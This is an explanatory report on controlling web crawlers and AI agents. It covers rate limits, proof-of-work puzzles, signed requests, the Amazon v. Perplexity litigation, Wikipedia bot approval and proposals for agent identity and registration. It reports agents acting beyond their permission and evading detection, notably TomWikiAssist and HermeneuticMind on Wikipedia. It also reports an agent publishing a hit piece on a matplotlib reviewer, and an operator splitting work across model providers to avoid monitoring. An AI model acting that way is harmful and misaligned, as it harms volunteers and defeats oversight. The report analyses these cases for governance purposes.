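If a server limits each client to one request a second, a crawler with a thousand identities can obey the limit and still send a thousand requests a second. This is a Sybil attack. Websites are especially exposed to it because they usually identify a client by its internet address, and crawler operators can rent addresses in bulk, including those of ordinary homes. A limit per address cannot catch a crawler that spreads its requests across enough of them. Drew DeVault, who runs the code-hosting site SourceHut, wrote in 2025 that crawlers were reaching it from tens of thousands of addresses, each of which sent no more than one request in any period he tried to measure.

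The limit can also hit the wrong people. If 500 students share their university's address, each gets on average one request every 500 seconds.

An owner could instead cap total requests, which a crawler can't evade by using more identities. Suppose the server can handle 200 requests a second, and receives 1,000 from the crawler and 50 from readers. If it refuses the excess at random, it serves about 19% of each group's requests, so readers get fewer than 10 of their 50. The cap keeps the server running, but most readers effectively can't use the site.

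### Computational puzzles

Owners can also make each identity require more computation. Anubis, a program released by the developer Xe Iaso in January 2025, gives the visitor's browser a puzzle before showing the page. The browser must find a number that, when combined with text from the server, produces a scrambled result beginning with a certain number of zeros. It can only do this by trial and error, while the server can check the answer in a single step. Each digit of the result can take 16 values, so if the first four must be zeros, the browser needs 16⁴ = 65,536 attempts on average.

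A phone that makes 200,000 attempts a second would solve the puzzle in a third of a second. A crawler's operator can run faster code, perhaps 10 million attempts a second on one processor core. Even if each of 5 million pages had a new puzzle, one core would solve them all in about nine hours and would cost very little to rent. With five zeros, the core would need six days, but the phone's owner would wait more than five seconds per puzzle.

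The puzzle therefore works mainly against crawlers that cannot run the code. The open-source project GNOME received about 81,000 requests in the two and a half hours after it installed Anubis, and about 3% of them included a solution. Some of the rest may have come from people who gave up or whose browsers block such code. In August 2025, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that AI crawlers had started solving the puzzles.

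Most of the burden falls on readers, especially those with old phones. Useful bots, such as those run by web archives, also fail the test unless the site owner can recognise and exempt them.

### Signed requests

Programs normally identify themselves to a website with a user-agent string, a short text that anyone can fake. Web Bot Auth is a method that replaces this claim with a cryptographic signature:

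1. The bot's operator creates two matching keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other on its own website.
2. The bot signs each request with the secret key. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time.
3. The site looks up the published key and uses it to check the signature.

Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, and a copied signature fails on other sites or after it expires. OpenAI was signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025. The method builds on a finished IETF standard for signing web messages, but the working group that the IETF formed for bots in 2025 had only drafts at the start of 2026.

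Signing requests takes a large operator little effort. It also lets sites set better rate limits, because they can count a thousand addresses that use one key as one client. But an operator who wants to evade the limits can choose not to sign. A site can refuse unsigned bots only if it can tell them from people, which again requires puzzles and guesswork.

A valid signature also does not show how the bot will behave. Anyone can register a new web address for about ten dollars and publish a new key there, so losing an identity matters only to an operator with a reputation. Sites may respond by admitting only well-known operators, probably from a list that a company such as Cloudflare maintains. That would make access harder for newcomers and small research projects. Broader schemes for identifying agents, which the next section covers, face the same problem.

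### Payment per request

A site that can recognise a crawler can charge it for access. Cloudflare began testing such a system, pay per crawl, in July 2025. A crawler that requests a page without offering payment gets an error code, "402 Payment Required", and a price. It can then repeat the request and agree to pay, or it can state a maximum price in advance. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the site's owner. Crawlers have to sign their requests because otherwise one company could charge its crawling to another.

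Charging for pages puts the cost on whoever takes them. At $0.002 per page, copying a site of 5 million pages would cost $10,000. A large AI company could easily afford that for one site, but the charge could end a student's research project. Site owners can give such users free access, but someone then has to check who qualifies.

The price also has an upper limit. If an operator can disguise its crawler and rent residential IP addresses for a tenth of a cent per page, it saves money by evading any higher charge, unless it fears a lawsuit or bad publicity. Sites therefore need effective blocking before they can expect crawlers to pay. A crawler can also look for a free copy of the page on another site.

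Wikimedia lets anyone reuse its articles but sells companies a fast, reliable feed of them. Because the feed is better than crawling, customers have a reason to stop crawling even when nobody can force them to.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

All these controls assume that website owners may decide which programs to admit. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity tests whether US computer-crime law supports the owner when a customer sends the program.

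Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, explains that to shop on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for its next step. Amazon's servers receive requests only from the customer's browser.

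Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. The main dispute was over disclosure. Perplexity did not give the Assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon see when an agent was active and block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first detected and blocked the Assistant.

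Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information, causing at least $5,000 of losses within a year.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems until the case was decided and required it to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. She indicated that it was a close call. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that had sent messages through Facebook with its users' permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The injunction never took effect because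 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Judge Smith reasoned as follows:

- The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or an organisation. The Assistant is a tool, so it cannot be the one who accesses Amazon.
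- Perplexity would be responsible if it had used the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers. But its own servers never contacted Amazon's, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not enough to count as entry. The user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.
- Courts must read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation could also make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

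He distinguished the case from Power Ventures, where the court had assumed without discussion that the company accessed Facebook. He also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but he considered this too abstract because customers had chosen to use the Assistant. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

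In the dispute over Perplexity's AI shopping agent, the court ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to prove "access" under two laws, on the facts presented so far. It left open claims for civil wrongs and cases in which Perplexity exercises more control over the agent. It added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar such traffic.

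Under the ruling, much depends on where the software runs. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) advises retailers that computer-access claims will be harder to sustain against an agent that works through the customer's own account and device. If the agent used a browser in its developer's data centre, the developer's servers would contact the shop directly, and a court might decide differently, even though the shop would receive the same requests and lose the same advertising.

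In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman comments on the ruling. He expects courts to examine exactly what each provider does for its users. At some undefined point, the provider would become the legally relevant actor. He warns of inconsistent judgments and expensive defences.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. In an amended complaint, Amazon relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. By 1 December, the district judge had dismissed part of the new complaint but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones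 and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. If Perplexity's servers are more directly involved on those devices, the main reason for the August ruling may not apply to them.

Amazon also turned to technical measures. On 20 September, it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the places where Muse could shop. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

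### What platforms, users and publishers want

Amazon argues that an agent that buys from other businesses should operate openly and respect their decision not to take part. Constantin reports that Amazon compares this to the relationship between food delivery apps and restaurants. The comparison is partly convincing, because a shop must handle the returns and complaints when an agent orders the wrong thing. A shop also has good reason to worry about software that holds customers' passwords, although Amazon's evidence on security did not persuade the court.

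But Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping agents out. It launched its own AI agents in 2025, and a right to refuse any agent would let it exclude competing ones. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's explanation that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

The main argument on the users' side is that people may choose their own software. Nobody needs a shop's approval to use a particular browser or password manager. The digital-rights group EFF supports the ruling, arguing that users, not Perplexity, operate the Assistant. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. If a website's disapproval were enough to make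 access a crime, ordinary activities such as comparing prices could become risky.

A user's permission does not account for the burden an agent puts on others, though. A person might look at ten products before buying one, while an agent could open 500. Amazon can at least limit requests per account, and creating a thousand convincing customer accounts is harder than renting a thousand IP addresses. Amazon also earns money when the agent places an order.

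Publishers are in a weaker position because their pages are often open to anyone without an account, and they may earn nothing when an agent summarises an article for its user. If they cannot refuse or charge such agents, they have less reason to publish on the open web, and the agents would eventually have less to read. But a large newspaper can negotiate payment far more easily than a small blog, and every new barrier also hinders archives and researchers.

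Goldman warns that if websites could set binding limits on access through their terms, people might have to check whether they were allowed to visit each site. He also thinks server operators need some power to keep out hostile traffic, but expects them to claim more than they need.

Disclosure is the hardest point to settle. A website owner needs to know that a visitor is an agent to set suitable limits, but the owner can easily use the same information to block every agent that competes with its own. Developers therefore have a reason to hide their agents unless something prevents unfair blocking.

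### The draft AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would give agents access in return for openness and loyalty to their users. Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released the draft for comment on 29 June 2026, before introducing a bill.

A US senator's draft legislation would apply to online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. According to Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*, users could choose an agent to shop, post or change settings for them on the same terms that apply to the users themselves. Platforms would have to maintain an interface for these agents, and could not change the interface or its terms to block agents unreasonably. A change that substantially had this effect would also be illegal, even if the platform gave another reason for it.

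Agents would also have duties. The user would have to expressly authorise the agent for a limited purpose and could withdraw the authorisation at any time. The agent could not use personal data for advertising, profiling or sale. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would keep a registry of trusted agents.

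Platforms' own agents would also have to put users first. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, gives the example of Amazon's Alexa, which would have to act in the shopper's interests instead of Amazon's. She compares the right to choose an agent to the right to keep a phone number when changing phone companies, which made switching easier.

Checking whether an agent is loyal to its user is harder than checking whether a phone number has been transferred. Suppose an agent buys a kettle for $32 when a similar one costs $29. It may have favoured a seller that pays its developer, or it may have judged that the user would prefer faster delivery. Goodman points out that agents would need a usable description of what each consumer wants, and consumers would need to understand what their agents do. Neither exists yet, which she thinks is probably why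 Warner released only a discussion draft.

The draft would settle part of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, since Amazon could no longer refuse a registered agent just because it competes with Alexa. Much would still depend on what counts as unreasonable blocking. A platform might justify a strict rate limit by citing server load, and a regulator would need the platform's own data to check whether the limit was necessary.

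Most publishers have far fewer than 50 million customers, the draft's threshold, so it would not require them to admit agents. It also would not help them with crawlers that ignore robots.txt, because those crawlers act for companies that want copies of the pages, not for users who have authorised an agent.

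## Registering agents before they act: Wikipedia's bots and proposals for agent identity

Most website operators learn about an agent only when it sends requests. English Wikipedia, which anyone may edit, requires operators of automated editing programs, called bots, to apply for approval before running them. It has allowed bots since 2002. Several recent proposals would extend registration to agents in general, so that a shop, a bank or another agent could find out who is responsible for an unfamiliar agent.

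### How a Wikipedia bot gets approval

Volunteers run the scheme. Applications go to a Bot Approvals Group, whose members need the community's approval. The group checks whether each bot works and whether other editors want its task done. ClueBot NG, a bot that finds and undoes vandalism, went through its trials in late 2010.

Wikipedia's bot policy requires each bot to have its own account, with a name that shows it is automated and a page that identifies its operator. The operator has to repair any damage the bot does, and should already be an editor in good standing with experience of similar tasks. Only an administrator may operate a bot with administrator powers, so nobody can gain those powers by running a bot.

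The operator then files a public request that states exactly what the bot will do and how often and how fast it will run. General requests fail, as in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/Arjunaraocbot*, where an operator asked for permission to run search-and-replace scripts as the need arose. He had run the bot on the Telugu Wikipedia for over ten years, but the request failed in 2024. A reviewer told him to state one specific task and objected that the bot had started editing before it had approval.

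ClueBot NG's task was precise but risky, because a bot that undoes vandalism can also remove good edits. The policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, even spelling corrections, but it lets them undo vandalism if the community accepts the rate of false positives (good edits wrongly removed). ClueBot NG's operators can set this rate. According to their documentation, the bot caught about 55% of vandalism when they allowed it to remove 0.25% of good edits, and it catches about 40% at the stricter limit of 0.1%. For every 100,000 good edits and 5,000 acts of vandalism, the bot removes 150 fewer good edits at the stricter limit but leaves 750 more acts of vandalism for people to find.

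A bot then goes through a short supervised trial. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), an editor asks why ClueBot NG flagged an edit as possible vandalism, and a developer replies that the bot had failed to recognise the codes for text colours. Another editor complains that the bot's warning was harsh and did not make clear that he could reverse its decision, a problem that a test of accuracy on old edits would not have uncovered.

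In 2008, bot trials usually covered 50 or 100 edits, according to Wikipedia's *Bot policy/Archive 23* (2008). The subject came up because a faulty bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours, or about eight a minute. Bots normally need explicit approval only to exceed twenty edits a minute, so the speed limit would not have stopped it. A trial instead limits the total damage a bot can do. It can still miss rare faults, because a bot that gets 1% of its edits wrong has a 37% chance of completing 100 edits without a mistake, yet would make about 10,000 mistakes over a million edits.

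After approval, the account receives a "bot" flag, which lifts some technical limits and hides its edits from the default list of recent changes. Volunteers who read that list then have fewer edits to check, but fewer people are likely to notice a fault that develops later. Under the policy, operators should therefore run all but the most urgent tasks slowly enough for people to review the edits. Bots can also adjust to the load on the database by including a maximum backlog with each request. If the actual backlog is larger, the server refuses the request and the bot waits.

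The policy suggests that a bot should check a page that other people can edit, and stop if someone has used that page to turn it off. Wikipedia's *User:cyberbot I* has a switch for each of the bot's tasks and an emergency switch for the whole bot. Any administrator can block an unapproved bot without further discussion, and an approved bot that goes beyond its task may also be blocked. Approval lapses if both the bot and its operator have been inactive for two years.

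A bot's stated task can grow over time. Wikipedia's *Village pump (policy)/Archive 179* records a 2023 dispute that arose from MalnadachBot, which had made millions of edits under an approval that had widened. The editors were arguing about replacing outdated formatting codes, which often changes nothing a reader can see.

The scheme has two advantages that most open environments lack. Wikipedia controls its own pages, so a block takes effect at once. Bot operators also have something to lose, because an editor's good standing takes a long time to earn and does not transfer to a new name. In the earlier deterrence condition, k is therefore high for anyone who qualifies to run a bot.

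### When approved bots undo each other's work

Approval covers one bot and one task, so two bots that passed their trials can still conflict. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues counted how often bots reversed one another's edits in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reversed other bots' edits 105 times over the ten years, while the average person reversed other people's edits about three times. They interpreted many of these reversals as conflicts, some of which lasted for years.

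Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker disputed this reading in a replication published later that year. They combined the counts with a close study of the bots' activity and what their developers had written about it. They concluded that most of the reversals were routine maintenance, which looks the same as conflict in a count of reversals. For example, if editors rename an article and later restore the old title, bots will update the links and then change them back. In 2013, when a central database took over the links between language editions, bots removed huge numbers of links that other bots had added.

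Geiger and Halfaker's explanation is more convincing because they looked at the reasons for the edits. They did find some genuine conflicts. Registration cannot prevent these, but it helps to end them because each operator can see who runs the other bot and contact them.

### Language-model agents on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors have been much less welcoming to language models than to conventional bots. In August 2025, they adopted a policy that allows quick deletion of obviously machine-written articles. On 20 March 2026, they prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite article content, except to suggest copyedits to an editor's own writing or help with translation. The earlier guideline had barred only new articles written from scratch. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion and supported the change overwhelmingly (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules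 against AI-generated content*).

Volunteers' workload and accuracy were two reasons for the change. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that reports about language models were overwhelming editors. Wikipedia's cofounder Jimmy Wales told the news agency AFP that AI could alert editors to niche news, but that he did not trust it to edit directly (*Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*).

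Shortly before the prohibition, an editor applied the older bot rules to an agent called TomWikiAssist. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised its writing as machine-generated on 6 March 2026. When they raised this, the agent acknowledged that it ran on Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on its own. The editor blocked it for running without approval. Wikipedia's 2002 approach to bots was therefore enough to remove the agent once somebody had noticed it.

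Another editor had posted a string of characters meant to make Claude stop responding. The agent stopped the first time but not the second, and an editor found evidence that its operator had changed its code in between. Using such a string doesn't require agents to be registered, but it works only on one company's models and only until an operator filters it out. Anyone could also use it to disable an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

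After being blocked, the agent filed a conduct complaint on its talk page and then published blog posts about its treatment. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that its operator, a technology executive, admitted he "might have suggested" writing about the experience, so the posts may not have been spontaneous. He had set the agent to work because he thought Wikipedia lacked important articles. Under the normal procedure, he would have had to show that other editors wanted a bot to add them.

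The agent had also published, without being asked, what it said was its operator's full name. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's real identity, and editors could not tell whether the name was correct. An agent's own claim about who operates it is therefore a poor substitute for an operator who registers and confirms the connection.

The bigger gap is in detecting agents, because Wikipedia's rules assume that bots edit quickly and in bulk, whereas a language-model agent can work at a person's pace. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and sent its edits through residential internet addresses. It was also blocked, but only after it had changed a range of articles. Since December 2025, an automatic filter has checked edits for signs of AI-generated text, and in September 2026 Wikipedia added a warning for people who paste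 text that still carries a chatbot's hidden labels. An agent that removes the labels or edits without the usual on-screen editor would not trigger that warning.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Open-source software projects also depend on volunteers, who review changes that outsiders propose. In February 2026, an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code.

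The project was matplotlib, a charting tool for the programming language Python with about 130 million downloads a month. jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces an account by the volunteer, Scott Shambaugh. Coding agents had caused a surge of poor contributions, so the project required any new code to have a person behind it who could show that they understood it.

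Willison (2026) notes that an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement in response to a task labelled "Good first issue". Projects commonly set such tasks aside for beginners. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was open only to people. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It later posted an apology.

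Its operator came forward anonymously some days later. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's blog The Shamblog, reproduces the operator's account. The agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and called this a social experiment. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

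The agent's instructions, as the operator published them, told it to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an "asshole". They contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent may have written some lines itself, because the file invited it to revise its instructions as it went along.

Nobody has independently verified this account. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. His evidence includes a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity and long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. This is good evidence that software wrote the text, but weaker evidence about who decided to attack him, because an agent following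 a one-line instruction would have been just as fast.

The operator's identity matters whichever explanation is right. Someone gave the agent a public website and let it publish without review, but the public had only an account name, which the operator could abandon. The operator also switched between several companies' models so that no single company would see everything the agent did. A company monitoring its models for misuse would have had only part of the record.

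The case also shows why reviewers' time is a common-pool resource. Anyone can submit code to an open project, and an hour spent reviewing one submission is not available for another. The effort of writing code used to limit the number of submissions that were unlikely to be accepted. Few people would spend three hours writing a change with a 2% chance of acceptance. If an agent can write it for 50 cents, its principal pays about $25 for each accepted change and may consider that a bargain. But if each review takes half an hour, volunteers spend about 25 hours reviewing for each accepted change.

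The loss is greater when an agent takes a task meant for beginners. Experienced developers could often do such a task faster than they can review a newcomer's attempt, but they leave it open because some newcomers learn the project and become reviewers. An agent that completes the task takes that opportunity from a newcomer and may never return.

Matplotlib's rule puts some of the effort back on the person submitting the code, although that person could give the reviewer's questions to an agent and copy its answers. One reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested charging agents $100 per submission. At a 2% acceptance rate, that would raise the cost of an accepted change from $25 to $5,025, but an operator could avoid the fee by passing the agent off as human.

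### What an agent identifier would contain

Alan Chan, an AI governance researcher, and various co-authors have developed the most detailed proposals for connecting agents to the people behind them. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggests identifying each running instance of a system, such as one conversation with a chatbot, because instances of the same model can work for different people with different permissions. The table applies this idea to an invented agent that books flights.

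| Part of the identifier | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | A number for this copy of the agent | Distinguishes it from other copies of the same product |
| System | Developer, product and model version | Shows what others know about the software |
| Principal | A sealed link to the traveller's verified identity | Lets an investigator find a responsible person |
| Authority | May spend up to $800 on flights until Friday | Lets the airline refuse a larger purchase |
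| Certificates | A tester's statement that the agent confirms prices before paying | Supports a claim that the airline cannot check itself |
| Incident record | A link to past complaints and their outcomes | Helps the airline decide how much to trust it |

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and co-authors, separates the tasks of such a system. Identity binding connects an agent's actions to a person or organisation with legal standing. Certification supports claims about how the agent behaves. An identifier makes this information available to parties that deal with the agent. These distinctions are useful because an agent can be badly built even if its owner is known, or have no traceable owner even if it passes every test.

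The connection to a principal could build on systems that already let people use one account to log in to many websites. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose three digital credentials. For the flight booking, they would work like this:

1. A service that already knows the traveller issues a credential that confirms who she is.
2. The agent's provider issues another that describes the agent.
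3. The traveller signs a third, which names the agent and states what it may do for her.
4. The airline checks all three before it accepts the booking.

The traveller can cancel the third credential without affecting her own account or anyone else's use of the agent. The credential should expire quickly, or the airline should check it again before payment, to avoid the problem of the purchasing agent whose limit changed during a negotiation.

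Even perfect credentials show only that the traveller authorised the agent to book flights, not whether she wanted this flight or whether a malicious web page had misled the agent. A complete log of the agent's actions would help answer those questions, but would contain much more private information.

Even the identifier alone raises a privacy problem. If an agent used the same number to buy medicine, look for a job and contact a lawyer, companies could combine their records and learn a great deal about its principal. The sealed link in the table partly protects the principal, because the airline would know that a verified person exists without learning who it is. But somebody must hold the key, and a government could demand it or a thief could steal it.

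Steven Adler and colleagues suggest stronger protection in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer gives each person at most one credential, which they can use to prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. The proof produces a different pseudonym for each site. A site can therefore block a pseudonym or limit how many agents use it, but two sites cannot compare pseudonyms to track the person. For the same reason, a site cannot warn others about an abusive operator by sharing the pseudonym.

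### Who would issue the identifiers

Without an issuer, identifiers cannot prevent Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. John Douceur, the computer scientist whose 2002 paper named the attack, showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, participants in a network cannot reliably establish that two identities belong to different parties, except under unrealistic assumptions. Tests such as solving puzzles measure resources, so a party with a hundred times the computing power of an ordinary user can pass as a hundred users.

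Governments, banks and large online platforms already verify people's identities, so each could become the widely trusted issuer that Reid and colleagues found missing. Technology companies could move fastest, but they also sell agents. A company that issued identifiers and ran a popular agent could charge competitors more or delay their applications. It might also refuse identifiers to agents that people build from free software, which would force their owners to buy a commercial agent instead.

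Having several independent issuers reduces that power but weakens the limit on identities. If five issuers each give one credential per person, a person can collect five. The issuers could compare records to find duplicates, though people would lose some privacy. Websites are also exposed to the mistakes of the least careful issuer they accept. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified the identity of websites, and created false certificates for Google and others. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt. This response worked largely because a few browser makers could act for almost everyone, so it relied on the kind of concentrated power that having several issuers is meant to avoid.

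A legitimate company may need a thousand agents. A website could apply its limits to the company as a whole only if the agents' credentials showed which of them share a principal, at least within that website.

### Reputation scores and incident reports

A registry can help others choose among agents if it records how each has behaved. The simplest score is an average of customers' ratings, which a dishonest operator can easily manipulate. If an agent has ten genuine ratings that average 2 out of 5, and its operator creates 40 fake customers who each give it a 5, the average rises to 4.4.

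Weighting ratings by the amount spent makes this more expensive. If the ten genuine customers spent $1,000 in total and the 40 false ones spend $1 each, the weighted average rises only to about 2.1. To reach 4.4, the operator would have to spend $4,000 on false sales, but would get back everything except the marketplace's commission, which would be $200 at 5%. That may be a small price for a reputation that helps the agent win large contracts.

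Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no useful score can resist Sybil attacks if it depends only on the pattern of who rated whom. An attacker can copy the entire pattern with false identities and put one of them in the position of the best-rated participant. The score then has no basis for ranking that identity below the original. A score can resist the attack if it starts from raters the user already trusts and counts other ratings only through chains that begin with them. This makes it harder for an honest newcomer to gain a reputation, because nobody in those chains has dealt with the newcomer yet.

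Ratings also become outdated when an agent's model, instructions or owner changes. A registry could attach the record to the principal as well as the agent, and date each substantial change so that customers know which ratings came from an earlier version.

Incident reports are slower than ratings but can reveal patterns that no single customer would notice. Suppose an agent causes harm once in every thousand dealings, and 50 shops each deal with it 100 times. Each shop has about a 10% chance of seeing any harm, and a shop that does will probably treat it as bad luck. Together the shops can expect about five incidents. If the reports carry the same identifier, an investigator can see that they concern one agent.

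The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from its 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, combines these ideas. It calls for standard identifiers, model registries, and reports of incidents before they grow into wider failures. It also calls for continuous monitoring and automatic containment, which would work faster than a person reading reports.

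Reports need checking before they count against an agent or its principal. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) carries Shambaugh's account under a heading that describes the attack as alleged. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Ars Technica withdrew an article about the case because it contained quotations that AI had fabricated. A registry that accepted reports automatically could punish an innocent operator because of a similar error, or because a competitor deliberately filed a false report. The accused operator therefore needs a way to respond, and the registry needs people to review disputes, though their time is also limited.

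### What developers disclose today

Developers mostly publish too little for a registry to fill in much of an agent's identifier from their documents. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no published information about testing by outsiders. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it.

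Most of the agents also did not identify themselves as AI by default to the websites and people they interacted with. At least six sent requests that resembled those of an ordinary person's browser, and only ChatGPT's agent signed its requests cryptographically.

A developer with missing documents may still have done testing, and some developers may share results privately with business customers. But a stranger's agent or a small website can check only the public record. The index also covers prominent products, while MJ Rathbun was one person's combination of free software and several companies' models. No single developer could have published a safety evaluation of that combination.

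### Markets that admit only verified agents

One way to reach operators who would not register voluntarily is to make registration a condition for something they want, such as access to a market.

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe markets in which agents trade with one another, and classify these markets by how freely money and goods can pass between them and the human economy. They expect a market with very open borders to emerge unless people deliberately design it otherwise. Agents could then coordinate on a large scale, but a crash in that market could spread quickly to people's savings and jobs. They suggest building markets with controlled borders. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which shares several authors, adds that such a market should have audits, reputation management and oversight.

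One way to control the border of an agent market could be to limit how much of its currency can be converted to money. Suppose agents trade computing time for credits, and each principal may exchange at most $500 of credits for money a day. With 2,000 principals, no more than $1 million can leave the market in a day, however much prices move inside it. If the limit applied to each agent instead, one principal with a thousand agents could take out $500,000 a day.

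Admission could also have levels. An unregistered agent might look at prices, and a registered one could make small purchases. Large trades might require a deposit and a certificate from an independent tester. ClueBot NG moved from a supervised trial to full operation in a similar way, but a market's operators would have to judge thousands of agents whose tasks are less clearly defined than removing vandalism. Costly tests would favour large companies, as high deposits do.

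Two companies' agents could also evade a border by agreeing on a price inside the market and settling the bill by ordinary bank transfer. Banks and payment services would have to enforce the border, and could do so only if they could recognise which payments came from such deals. A border that is too strict would encourage this evasion, because honest businesses also sometimes need to move money quickly.

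The Cooperative AI Foundation's memo proposes other reasons to register, including insurance and purchasing standards. An insurer could refuse to cover unidentified agents, and a government department could decline to buy from companies that use them. These incentives work on organisations that want insurance or contracts but have little effect on an anonymous hobbyist.

A website can restrict agents that never register only by limiting what it offers to anyone it cannot identify. That may protect a shop's checkout or a project's review queue, but it would not have prevented the attack on Shambaugh, because publishing the post required only a blog. Requiring everyone who publishes online to prove their identity would cover blogs too, but it would do serious harm by exposing whistleblowers, dissidents and people who want to write under another name.

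## Laws and official guidance written for AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Governments can impose duties on anyone who offers an AI agent in their territory, but few have done so yet. According to a Chinese-language survey on Mondaq, most countries have no law specifically about AI agents and rely on policy papers, standards and guidance. The table compares five of the main texts. Only the first is a law in force, and its drafters finished it before capable agents existed.

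| | Legal force | Who owes the duties | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet | Providers and professional users of AI systems, and developers of general-purpose models | For most breaches, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 (proposed 11 November 2026) | None until the EU's legislators agree on a text | Businesses that offer consumers software able to make contracts | 6% of worldwide turnover |
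| China's opinions on agents (8 May 2026) | Policy document | Mainly government bodies, with expectations of companies | None of its own |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI (January 2026) | Voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents | None |
| UK regulators' joint statement (30 October 2026) | Guidance on existing law | Businesses that offer or use agents | None of its own, but up to 10% of worldwide turnover under consumer law |

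### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers software that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs what to do, a definition broad enough to include most agents. The duties it imposes depend mainly on what a system is for, not on how independently it acts. The heaviest duties apply to listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit.

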